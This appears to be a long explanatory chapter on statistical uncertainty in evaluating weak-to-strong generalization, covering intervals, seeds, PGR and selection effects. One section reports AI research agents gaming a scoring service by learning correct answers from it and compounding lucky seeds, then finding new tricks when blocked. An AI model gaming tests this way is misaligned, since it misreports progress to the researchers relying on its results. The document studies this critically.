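The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. With few scores, the approximation can be poor. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often. The intervals also failed for paired comparisons and for grouped questions.

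The failure is easiest to see when a score is 0% or 100%. If a student answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero and its interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the student can never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, a better formula that standard software includes, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for single scores and prefer Bayesian intervals for comparisons on small tests.

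Suppose that on those 20 questions the student alone is right four times and the supervisor alone never is. The normal approximation gives a lead of 20 points with an interval from about 2 to 38, and McNemar's approximate test gives p = 0.046. But only four questions separate the two, and if both were equally accurate, all four would favor the same one one time in eight. The exact p-value is therefore 0.125, and the mid-p value is 0.0625. A large test may not prevent this problem, because a student that copies its supervisor closely may differ from it on only a handful of several thousand questions. Researchers should check b + c, the number of questions that only one of the two got right, before trusting the approximation.

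### How often researchers report uncertainty

Few benchmark papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and only 16.0% did so. The review did not look separately at papers on weak supervision, and practice may have improved since 2024, but there is no reason to assume that a published lead comes with an error bar.

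Evaluations by human raters have had the same problem. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from a 2019 language conference and found that 69% of the comparisons in which people rated two systems' outputs used 100 items or fewer. With the typical three raters per item, that was too few to detect anything but large differences.

*CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) improves a large model's mathematical reasoning by showing it critiques of smaller models' mistakes. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 59.2% over five tests, while the best competing method, a majority vote among five attempts, averaged 59.0%. The main results have no error bars. To confirm a 0.2-point lead on a single test, a researcher would need about 39,000 questions, even if one method were right and the other wrong on only 2% of them. The claim that the method matches voting with less computation is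 more plausible, and it doesn't depend on the 0.2-point lead.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) is an example of careful reporting that takes little space. It gives an exact McNemar test and a 95% interval for each paired difference, and it corrects for having run 40 tests using Holm's method, in which the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/40, the next below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. The paper's retests show why question-by-question results are useful. In one group of 18 flawed items, Opus 5 gave the same verdict on only 11 across two runs, although the totals were similar, with 9 rejected on the first run and 8 on the second.

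### When the claim is about tasks in general

If a paper claims that students trained in a certain way beat their supervisors on language tasks in general, more questions about film reviews can't establish that. Suppose a student is tested on three tasks with 10,000 questions each, and it leads its supervisor by 5 points on the first, leads by 4 on the second and trails by 2 on the third. All three differences may be almost certainly real, yet they are little evidence of how the student would do on a fourth task. Its average lead is 2.3 points with a standard error of 2.2, and a t-test across the three tasks gives a p-value of about 0.4.

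The sample size for such a claim is the number of tasks, as Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, pointed out. Each task supplies one number, the difference between the two scores, and the researcher can choose among three common tests:

- The sign test counts the tasks on which the student wins and asks how often a fair coin would do as well. It ignores the size of the wins.
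- The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. It uses the sizes fully, but a single extreme task can distort it, and with few tasks it needs the differences to follow a normal curve.
- The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and compares the total rank of the wins with that of the losses. A very large difference still counts for more than a small one, but only through its rank.

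Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test for most comparisons of two methods, partly because a point gained on an easy task may not mean the same as a point gained on a hard one. In his example, tuning one setting of a decision-tree program improved its results on ten of 14 datasets, worsened them on two and made no difference on two. When the differences are ranked by size, the ranks of the wins add up to 93 and those of the losses to 12, with ties split between them. The improvement is significant at the 0.05 level, which requires the smaller total to be 21 or less. A sign test on the same data, again splitting the ties, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence from the Wilcoxon test is stronger because that test takes the size of the differences into account, and both losses were fairly small.

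With very few tasks, even a perfect record is not convincing by these standards. A student that wins on all five tasks gets a two-sided sign-test p-value of 0.0625. Wu and colleagues' method beat five-way voting on four of five tests, which gives a p-value of 0.375.

EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiment of Burns and colleagues on 25 language datasets, including the original 22. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. EleutherAI decided when to stop training each student by how well it matched the supervisor's labels on held-out examples, without using the correct answers. It scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect on four datasets, which left 21 that could show a difference.

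The student outscored its supervisor on all 21 datasets. If the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, and the datasets were independent, one of them would win all 21 about once in a million experiments. The true odds are less extreme because some of the datasets are closely related (the same set of science questions appears with and without supporting text), but the result is still much better evidence for the basic effect than any single dataset could provide. All 21 comparisons used the same pair of base models, so they provide little evidence about other pairs.

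EleutherAI then tested whether students improve further with the training objective that reinforces their own confident answers. Students did better with this objective on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a one-sided paired t-test gave p = 0.135 and a one-sided Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.079, and EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit was weak.

A one-sided sign test on 16 wins and 5 losses gives p = 0.013, so the choice of test matters here, probably because the losses were larger than the wins. The Wilcoxon result implies that the losses had an average rank of about 15 out of 21, compared with about 10 for the wins. The modified objective probably helps on most datasets of this kind, but it is much less clear that it helps on average, since its losses may be larger than its gains. A researcher should decide which of these claims to test before seeing the results. EleutherAI's other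 changes, such as retraining a fresh student on the first student's labels or removing suspicious labels, did not produce consistent gains either.

The number of tasks a claim needs depends mostly on how much the student's true lead varies between them. Suppose the lead averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 4 points across tasks, and each task has 500 questions, which gives each measured lead a standard error of 1.7 points. For 80% power, the researcher needs about 7.85 × (4² + 1.7²) / 3², or roughly 17 tasks. With 5,000 questions per task, the number falls only to about 15. A researcher with 10,000 questions in total would therefore learn far more from 20 tasks of 500 questions than from two tasks of 5,000, provided that the 20 tasks really differ from one another.

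## How much does the result change when the training is repeated?

If a researcher trains the film-review student again with the same labels and code, the new student will usually score differently. The first might lead its supervisor by 3 points and the second by 1, even on a test so large that the choice of questions hardly matters. This variation doesn't affect a claim about one finished student, where the uncertainty comes only from the test, but one student is only a single sample of what the training method produces.

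### What a seed changes

In fine-tuning, the seed usually sets the initial weights of a newly added output layer, the order of the training examples, and which parts of the network are switched off at random during training to prevent memorization. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much the first two matter. They fine-tuned the 2018 language model BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, combining up to 25 sets of initial weights for the output layer, which held only 0.0006% of the model's weights, with up to 25 orderings of the training examples.

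The scores had a standard deviation of 0.28 points on a task using sentences from film reviews, with 67,000 training examples. The standard deviation was 6.9 points on a task with only 2,500 training examples, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another. This was partly because some runs failed and did little better than always giving the most common answer. Fixing one source of randomness barely reduced the standard deviation on the smaller task, which was still 6.6 points when only the data order varied and 6.7 when only the initial weights did.

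Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared more sources of variation on five tasks, with 200 training runs for most of them. Drawing a different sample of data for training and testing had the largest effect, largely because the test sets were limited in size. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. Rerunning the automated search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, also added about as much variance as changing the initial weights, though researchers rarely repeat this search.

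A paper that reports "six seeds" may not have trained a model six times, because a seed can also determine which test problems are used. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used six seeds to select six different sets of 200 problems for one baseline model, which solved between 20.0% and 26.5% of the problems, depending on the set. This spread comes from the choice of problems, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated.

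Seeds can also control how a finished model samples its answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each without retraining them. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on two mathematics tests of 30 and 40 problems, and recommend at least ten evaluation runs on tests that small. In their standardized comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter model R1-Distill scored 28.7% on the 30-problem test, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On a 500-problem test, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

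Several papers had reported gains from training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged repeated evaluations, most of these models were not significantly better than R1-Distill. One model, DeepScaleR, was clearly better, scoring 37.0% on the 30-problem test. Because these evaluations only tested finished models, they can't show whether a second training run of the same method would do better or worse.

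### Why more runs cannot repair a small test

When a researcher trains several students and gives them all the same test, the uncertainty of their average score has two main parts:

variance of the mean score = seed variance / number of runs + question variance / number of questions

Seed variance describes how much true accuracy differs between runs, and question variance how much results differ between questions. The same formula works for the student's lead over its supervisor. In the earlier example, the lead was 3 points on 500 reviews and the questions alone gave it a standard error of 1.7 points. Suppose the true lead also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error of the average lead, in points, is then:

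| Runs | 500 questions | 5,000 questions | 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

With 500 questions, a hundred runs leave the standard error at 1.7 points, because every run faces the same small and possibly unrepresentative test. With one run, 50,000 questions leave it at 1.5 points, because they only measure that one student more precisely. (The figures for many runs are slightly too high. Part of the question variance is one student's luck on particular questions, and this averages out over runs.)

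If the claim is about a single student that has already been trained, the seed term drops out and only the question term remains, as long as nobody chose that student for its score on this test.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a researcher repeats the training a few times and the leads on the test have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the method's average lead on that test extends this far to either side:

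half-width = t × 1.5 / √(number of runs)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and replaces the usual 1.96 because a few runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For three runs, t is 4.30 and the interval is about ±3.7 points, so an average lead of 3 points is compatible with a method that makes students slightly worse than their supervisors. For ten runs, t is 2.26 and the interval is about ±1.1 points, so the same lead is good evidence of a real gain on this test.

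A researcher needs about 5 training runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points, 7 for a lead of 2 points and 20 for a lead of 1 point. These numbers assume the same spread between runs and a test so large that question noise is negligible.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, October 2026), a reinforcement learning study, found that it needed more runs because its scores varied more. It compared two small agents that search for a ball in a grid world, one with memory and one without. Both trained with the same 30 seeds, and each finished agent then took the test three more times, which separated differences between agents from luck during the test. With one evaluation per run, the comparison would need 3 pairs of runs to detect a 20-point difference in success rate, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Three evaluations per run would reduce the 43 only to 36, since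 most of the variation came from training. These counts come from one task and very small networks, so they shouldn't serve as a rule for language models.

Reveron-Fonseca also found that the grid-world maps mattered in the same way as test questions. Getting an interval of ±5 points for the difference required 21 pairs of runs for the 64 test maps, but 178 pairs for new maps. With only 64 maps, no number of runs was enough to reach that precision for the success rate of the memory-free agent alone.

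Someone who plans to train just one student also can't tell from the average lead alone how likely that student is to beat its supervisor. If the lead averages 1 point and has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, about 75% of students will beat their supervisors. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend using this kind of probability to compare two methods. They call a difference meaningful if one method wins at least 75% of the time, and also require evidence that its true probability of winning is above 50%. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of the meaningful differences.

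### Are some runs really better than others?

Two trained models that are equally accurate overall can still score differently on the same test, because they get different questions wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.15 points.

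Almost none of this difference carried over to new images. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was about 0.03 points, a fifth of the spread on the test set.

By Jordan's formula for two-choice questions, the variance in test scores between equally accurate runs is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of questions. For students that get 27% of 500 film reviews wrong, this gives a standard deviation of √(0.27/1,000), or 1.6 points. A spread of 1.5 points between runs on such a test might therefore appear even if the runs are equally accurate. The formula assumes that the runs' votes are calibrated, so that if 70% of runs call certain reviews positive, about 70% of those reviews are positive. Students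 that all learned the same mistakes from one supervisor could easily violate this assumption.

A researcher with many runs can avoid that assumption:

1. For each question, find the share of runs that answer it correctly, p, and calculate p(1 − p).
2. Add these up over all questions and divide by the square of the number of questions. This is the variance that equally accurate runs with independent mistakes would produce.
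3. Subtract it from the observed variance between the runs' scores. What remains is approximately the variance in true accuracy.

For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points and independent mistakes alone would produce one of 1.6, the true accuracies have a standard deviation of √(2.0² − 1.6²), or 1.2 points.

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that all runs are nearly equal. The first was unstable fine-tuning. Over 1,000 runs on a task of recognizing paraphrases, the larger version of BERT had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test and an estimated 2.08 points in true accuracy, compared with 0.80 and 0.21 for the smaller version. The second was a test that differs from the training data. For classifiers trained on photographs, true accuracy varied between runs by about 0.03 points on similar photographs but by 0.26 points on sketches. Weak-to-strong experiments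 resemble both cases, because the student is usually a large fine-tuned model and its training labels contain systematic errors that the test's reference answers ideally do not. Researchers should measure the variation between the student's runs rather than assume it is small.

Recent models can still vary a good deal between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, so a training method can give consistent results on some measures and not others.

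### A gain that changed sign

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on its own answers. In each of three rounds, the model answered about 250 mathematics problems eight times each. The researchers treated the most common answer to each problem as correct and fine-tuned the model on solutions that reached it, so the supervisor was the majority vote of the model's own attempts. For comparison, they also trained the model on correct solutions from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

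The test consisted of 60 difficult competition problems, with 128 attempts at each. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

| Source of the training solutions | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority vote | +3.3 | −1.5 | +0.7 | 0.8 ± 6.0 |
| Larger model | +13.0 | +14.7 | +15.8 | 14.5 ± 3.5 |

The intervals use the t-multiplier for three runs and cover only the variation between runs on these 60 problems. A paper based on seed 0 alone could have reported a 3.3-point gain from self-training, while one based on seed 1 alone could have reported harm. On a different set of 175 problems, the three majority-vote runs changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Another form of self-training, which kept only solutions with correct final answers, gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points on these problems with every seed.

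The change of sign probably came from training rather than measurement noise. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly tested the original model without training it, its accuracy on the 60 problems stayed between 17.5% and 18.0%, so noise accounts for little of the difference between seeds. They also compared each student with the untrained model on each problem. The seed-0 student had improved significantly on 19 of the 60 problems, and the other two on only four each. The same procedure found no improvements in any of eleven tests of the untrained model. Seed 0 therefore produced a student that really was better on these problems, but the method did not do so reliably.

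The untrained model's results also revealed problems with some common measures of improvement. The model appeared to lose 9 of 200 problems and gain 6 between two evaluations when it had one attempt per problem, at a setting meant to make answers repeatable. With 128 attempts per problem, it lost one and gained none. Another measure counts a problem as newly within reach if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. By this measure, 7 of 25 problems counted as newly within reach of the untrained model.

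Requiring two successes removed all seven. However, across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, an average of 5.8% of unreached problems still passed this stricter standard, so the control needs to be repeated too.

Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds. Three were enough to show that the larger model brought a large gain and that majority voting was unstable, but they are far too few to show that a method with this much variation has an average gain of one or two points.

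### Why the supervisor needs retraining too

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor is also the product of a training run. If a researcher trains ten students on one supervisor's labels, all ten are affected by the same random errors in those labels, and the researcher measures every student's lead against the same supervisor score. If the supervisor's training run happened to turn out worse than usual, every lead can look large.

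Suppose the lead has a standard deviation of 1.2 points between supervisors and a further 0.9 points between students of the same supervisor, for a total of 1.5. The average of ten students from ten supervisors has a standard error of 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points. The average of ten students from one supervisor has a standard error of √(1.2² + 0.9²/10), or about 1.2 points, which is only as precise as about one and a half complete repeats. The researcher would also see only the 0.9-point spread in these ten runs and calculate a 95% interval of ±0.6 points, which is too narrow.

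Bouthillier and colleagues found the same problem when they varied only the initial weights. Even on the task where this worked best, averaging up to 100 such runs was no better than averaging two complete repeats. Varying everything except the choice of training settings worked much better, and 100 such runs took 21 hours of computation, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 complete repeats.

If the claim is about a kind of supervisor, a complete repeat means redoing the whole experiment of Burns and colleagues, starting with a new random split of the training data that keeps questions about the same passage together. Each repeat has its own supervisor, labels, student and strong ceiling, and yields one lead and one PGR. If the supervisors are human, each repeat needs labels from different people. If the claim is about one particular supervisor, such as a model a company already uses, its labels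 can stay the same and only the student needs retraining.

Even these repeats usually start from the same pretrained models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well fine-tuned models generalized, across seven pretraining seeds with 14 fine-tuning runs each. That figure is probably too high in general, because the researchers chose the seven seeds to cover the full range of outcomes. But the pretraining seed also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in a random sample of 43. Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model repeatedly, so most results should be treated as specific to the pretrained models used.

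### How uncertain is the performance gap recovered?

PGR divides the student's lead by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so errors in all three scores affect it. If the errors are independent and small compared with the gap, its standard error is approximately:

standard error of PGR = √(a² + (1 − PGR)² × b² + PGR² × c²) / gap

Here a, b and c are the standard errors of the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's scores. Suppose each is 1 point. The results then depend heavily on the gap:

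| Supervisor, student, ceiling | Lead | Standard error of lead | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 73, 76 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 60, 70, 80 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Both students recovered half of the gap, but in the first experiment the true PGR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on the same test questions usually rise and fall together, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

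The approximation fails when the gap is small, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost anything. Fieller's method, a standard way of calculating an interval for a ratio, avoids the division. If the true PGR is p, then the following quantity should be zero apart from random error:

student − supervisor − p × (ceiling − supervisor)

The researcher calculates this quantity and its standard error for every possible p, and keeps the values of p for which the quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.95 for the first experiment above and 0.38 to 0.62 for the second. For scores of 70, 71 and 72, again with standard errors of 1 point, the method excludes no value of p. The two-point gap could be due to chance, so the data contain almost no information about the share of it that the student recovered. When the standard errors come from only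 a few repeats, the multiplier of 1.96 should again be replaced with one from the t-distribution.

A bootstrap interval is more flexible. The researcher randomly draws complete repeats from the experiment, with replacement, then draws test questions in the same way, using one set of drawn questions for all three models. The researcher calculates PGR from the redrawn data, does this several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval automatically accounts for scores that rise and fall together.

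However, the bootstrap can't account for variation that didn't appear in a handful of repeats. In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Scott Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) found that bootstrap intervals for reinforcement-learning scores were often too narrow. They concluded that, when every task counts equally, each algorithm needs at least 100 runs per task before the intervals are trustworthy. With three or five repeats, Fieller's method with a t-multiplier is probably better.

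PGR can also be misleading when the ceiling is below the supervisor. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), a supervisor scored 89.4% on an ethics task while the strong ceiling scored only 86.5%, and the paper treats PGR as invalid in such cases. A student scoring 88% there would be 1.4 points worse than its supervisor, yet its PGR would be about 0.5, the same as in the two experiments above. Papers should therefore report the difference between student and supervisor, with its own interval, beside PGR.

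## What happens when the best checkpoint, run or method is picked by its test score?

The error bars so far assume that the student wasn't chosen for its test score. But a researcher may train the film-review student with several seeds and methods, save checkpoints along the way, score them all on one test and report the best. The winner is probably a little better than the average candidate, but it probably also had some luck on the test, which inflates its reported score. This inflation is called the selection effect.

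### How much too good the best candidate looks

Suppose k candidates are all equally good, and each one's measured score differs from its true accuracy by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The size of the selection effect follows in three steps:

1. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one candidate's noise is below x points.
2. The noise of all k candidates is below x with probability Φ(x)<sup>k</sup>. For k = 20, this probability is one half at x = 1.8, so half of the time the best of 20 looks at least 1.8 points too good.
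3. Averaging over all possible values of x gives the expected overstatement, ∫ x · k · Φ(x)<sup>k−1</sup> · φ(x) dx, where φ is the normal density.

The result is 1.2 points for 5 candidates, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, but doubling the noise doubles it.

Candidates usually share some of their noise. If a test happens to contain many easy reviews, every score rises together, which doesn't help any candidate win. When any two candidates' noise has correlation r, the selection effect shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). With noise of 1 point it comes to:

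| Candidates | Independent noise | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Neighbouring checkpoints from one run give the same answer to nearly every question, so their noise is highly correlated, and choosing the best one inflates the score less than choosing among students trained from different seeds. On the 500-review test, the noise that such students don't share would be enough to make equally accurate ones differ by about 1.6 points. The best of 20 would then score about 3 points above its true accuracy, which is as large as the student's whole lead in the earlier example. Researchers usually score the supervisor only once, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

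An ordinary significance test doesn't correct for this selection. If 20 students were exactly as good as their supervisor and the 20 tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one student scored significantly better, compared with 2.5% for a single student.

When the candidates differ in true accuracy, part of the winner's advantage is real. In the previous section's example, the students' scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. True accuracy alone had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and luck alone had one of 1.6. The best of 20 students would score about 3.7 points above the average student. Only 36% of that lead (1.2²/2.0²) is real, so on new reviews it would shrink to about 1.3 points. With 5,000 reviews, the winner would score only 2.4 points above average, but about 2.1 of those would be real. A larger test therefore reduces the overstatement and helps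 pick a better student.

### Choosing a checkpoint with labels the supervisor lacks

Picking the best checkpoint by its test score also undermines the purpose of weak-to-strong experiments, which are supposed to show what a student can learn when nobody has correct labels. A researcher who uses correct labels to decide when to stop training gives the student information that its supervisor lacks, and a larger test can't solve this problem.

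The choice of stopping point can make a large difference because students gradually learn their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. Using the correct labels to choose the best stopping point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the final checkpoint and by 10 over stopping according to the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor scores 70% and the strong ceiling is 90%, 15 points of PGR equal 3 points of accuracy.

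Burns and colleagues said that using correct labels to decide when to stop training is not a valid method, and that the best scores may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy. Noise probably explains only a small part of the 15 points, since accuracy fell steadily in many runs. A student stopped at the right moment really would be more accurate on new questions, but nobody could have found that moment from the supervisor's labels alone.

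The same concern applies to choosing a method. Burns and colleagues scored their students against correct labels many times while developing methods, so they might have chosen methods that suited those particular models and tasks. To guard against this, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

In some settings, the student beats its supervisor only if training stops early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, for a simple neural network with plenty of training data, there is an early point in training when the student matches all the correct labels and disagrees with all the wrong ones. In the paper's experiments, accuracy often fell after this early phase, sometimes to the supervisor's level or below. The paper also describes conditions under which early stopping isn't necessary.

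A training method whose results depend less on when training stops would partly avoid the problem. Burns and colleagues found that, for the largest gaps between student and supervisor, using correct labels to choose the stopping point raised PGR by only about 5 points when the training objective reinforced the student's own confident answers, compared with 15 points for ordinary fine-tuning. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead improve both the labels and the training questions, and report a PGR of up to 100% on mathematics. That is the highest of several results, so it probably overstates the method's typical performance.

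### How much a few correct labels can contribute

Having a small set of correct labels is realistic in many applications. A company might pay an expert to label 200 reviews and use them to choose a checkpoint. This is reasonable, but the labels are then part of the student's supervision, and some of its advantage over its supervisor may be due to them.

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested how much such labels contribute. They studied eight language datasets whose training labels came from imperfect sources such as keyword rules. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with several methods designed for unreliable labels, and chose the training settings and stopping point in three ways:

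- With correct labels on a validation set (examples kept out of training for making such choices), every method produced models more accurate than the unreliable labels.
- With a validation set labelled by the same unreliable sources, the models barely improved on those labels.
- With no validation set and randomly chosen settings, the models did about as well as those chosen with unreliable labels.

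The improvement therefore depended almost entirely on correct labels, even though the methods appeared not to need them. About 30 per category were usually enough to get most of the benefit. But it was usually better to train directly on the correct labels. On most of the classification tasks, this beat one of the best methods for unreliable labels once there were 10 to 20 correct labels per category.

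Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied to *Weaker Than You Think* with *Stronger Than You Think*. They confirmed the result on the older datasets, where fewer than 200 correct labels were enough to match weak supervision on four of six tasks. On harder tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, matching it took more than 1,000 correct labels. However, Zhang and colleagues used correct labels to decide when to stop training on the unreliable ones. Their results show that unreliable labels can add a lot to a modest number of correct ones, but not that unreliable labels would be enough on their own.

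Large pretrained students seem to depend less on having their checkpoints chosen with correct labels. In EleutherAI's replication, which chose stopping points using only the supervisor's labels, the student still beat its supervisor on all 21 informative datasets. The basic weak-to-strong effect can therefore occur without correct labels for choosing checkpoints, although its reported size may depend on them.

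### Nine AI researchers with unlimited access to the test

Automating the search for a better method can make it much faster. In a study by Wen and colleagues, published by Anthropic in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working as agents raised PGR on chat preferences to 0.97, from the 0.23 that human researchers had reached.

Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared code and findings and chose their own experiments. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit a student's predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked and receive the student's PGR.

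The search took five days and 800 combined working hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. Without separate research directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached less than three times the human result.

Many of their methods were sensible. One, with a PGR of 0.78, used the large model's predictions before fine-tuning to estimate how likely each of the supervisor's labels was to be wrong, then trained the student on the corrected labels. Another reached 0.93 partly by training 16 students with different seeds and combining their predictions. Some of that gain may have come from averaging, which a group of supervisors could also use.

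Other attempts exploited the test. Some agents trained students with many seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation, so the effects of luck accumulated over generations. The agents also used the scoring service to learn some of the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the test.

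Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. The best of 1,000 equally good entries would, on average, score only 3.2 standard deviations above its true performance, so the noise in PGR would need a standard deviation of about 0.23, nearly a quarter of the scale. But this calculation assumes independent entries. An agent that adjusts each attempt in response to earlier scores can fit the test much more closely, because every score carries some information about the answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test had in effect become a validation set.

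Better evidence comes from the team's tests of two methods on mathematics and coding, which the agents had not used in their search. The team allowed some tuning of the settings but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. These results show that the agents found at least one useful method, but also that 0.97 is a poor estimate of how well even the best method works on a new task.

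In the trial on Anthropic's production system, the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. This is only weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail on larger models, because a different method had the highest PGR and might have done better. Anthropic describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that estimated label errors, which had a PGR of 0.78.

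### Why reused benchmarks have held up so well

There is fairly strong evidence that the selection effect has damaged popular benchmarks less than statisticians would expect, even though thousands of researchers have tuned models on the same few test sets for years.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models lost less than earlier ones, the opposite of what would be expected if the drops came from years of tuning on the old tests. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images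 were probably slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test during the competition, and a hidden part determines the final ranking. Scores on the two parts usually agreed closely, and even among the best entries, the visible score typically exceeded the hidden one by less than one point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition whose visible test had only 90 examples and another whose data came from seven people.

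The effect is small partly because similar models make similar mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. Luck raises the best score far less among a thousand similar models than among a thousand independent ones. The effect is also small because some settings are clearly better than others, so the same one wins on any reasonable test.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of training settings, then picked the best by validation score and again by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller paraphrase task. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, it didn't raise accuracy at all, nearly always because both methods led to the same combination.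 On all five datasets, the same model ranked first whichever score they used to choose the settings.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm when every model is tuned the same way, and that researchers should report it openly. But they warn that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation data favours the model tuned on the test set. Comparisons between a student and its supervisor are often uneven in this way. On the paraphrase task, tuning only the student on the test set would have given it an unfair advantage of more than a point, about the size of many claimed improvements. The experiments covered only a single random search of 30 settings, so a researcher or AI agent who learns from each score could inflate the result more.

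Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, had a similar imbalance. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers had submitted competing models, but the statistical problem they describe is real, because a company that tests 27 versions has many more chances of a lucky score than one that tests a single version.

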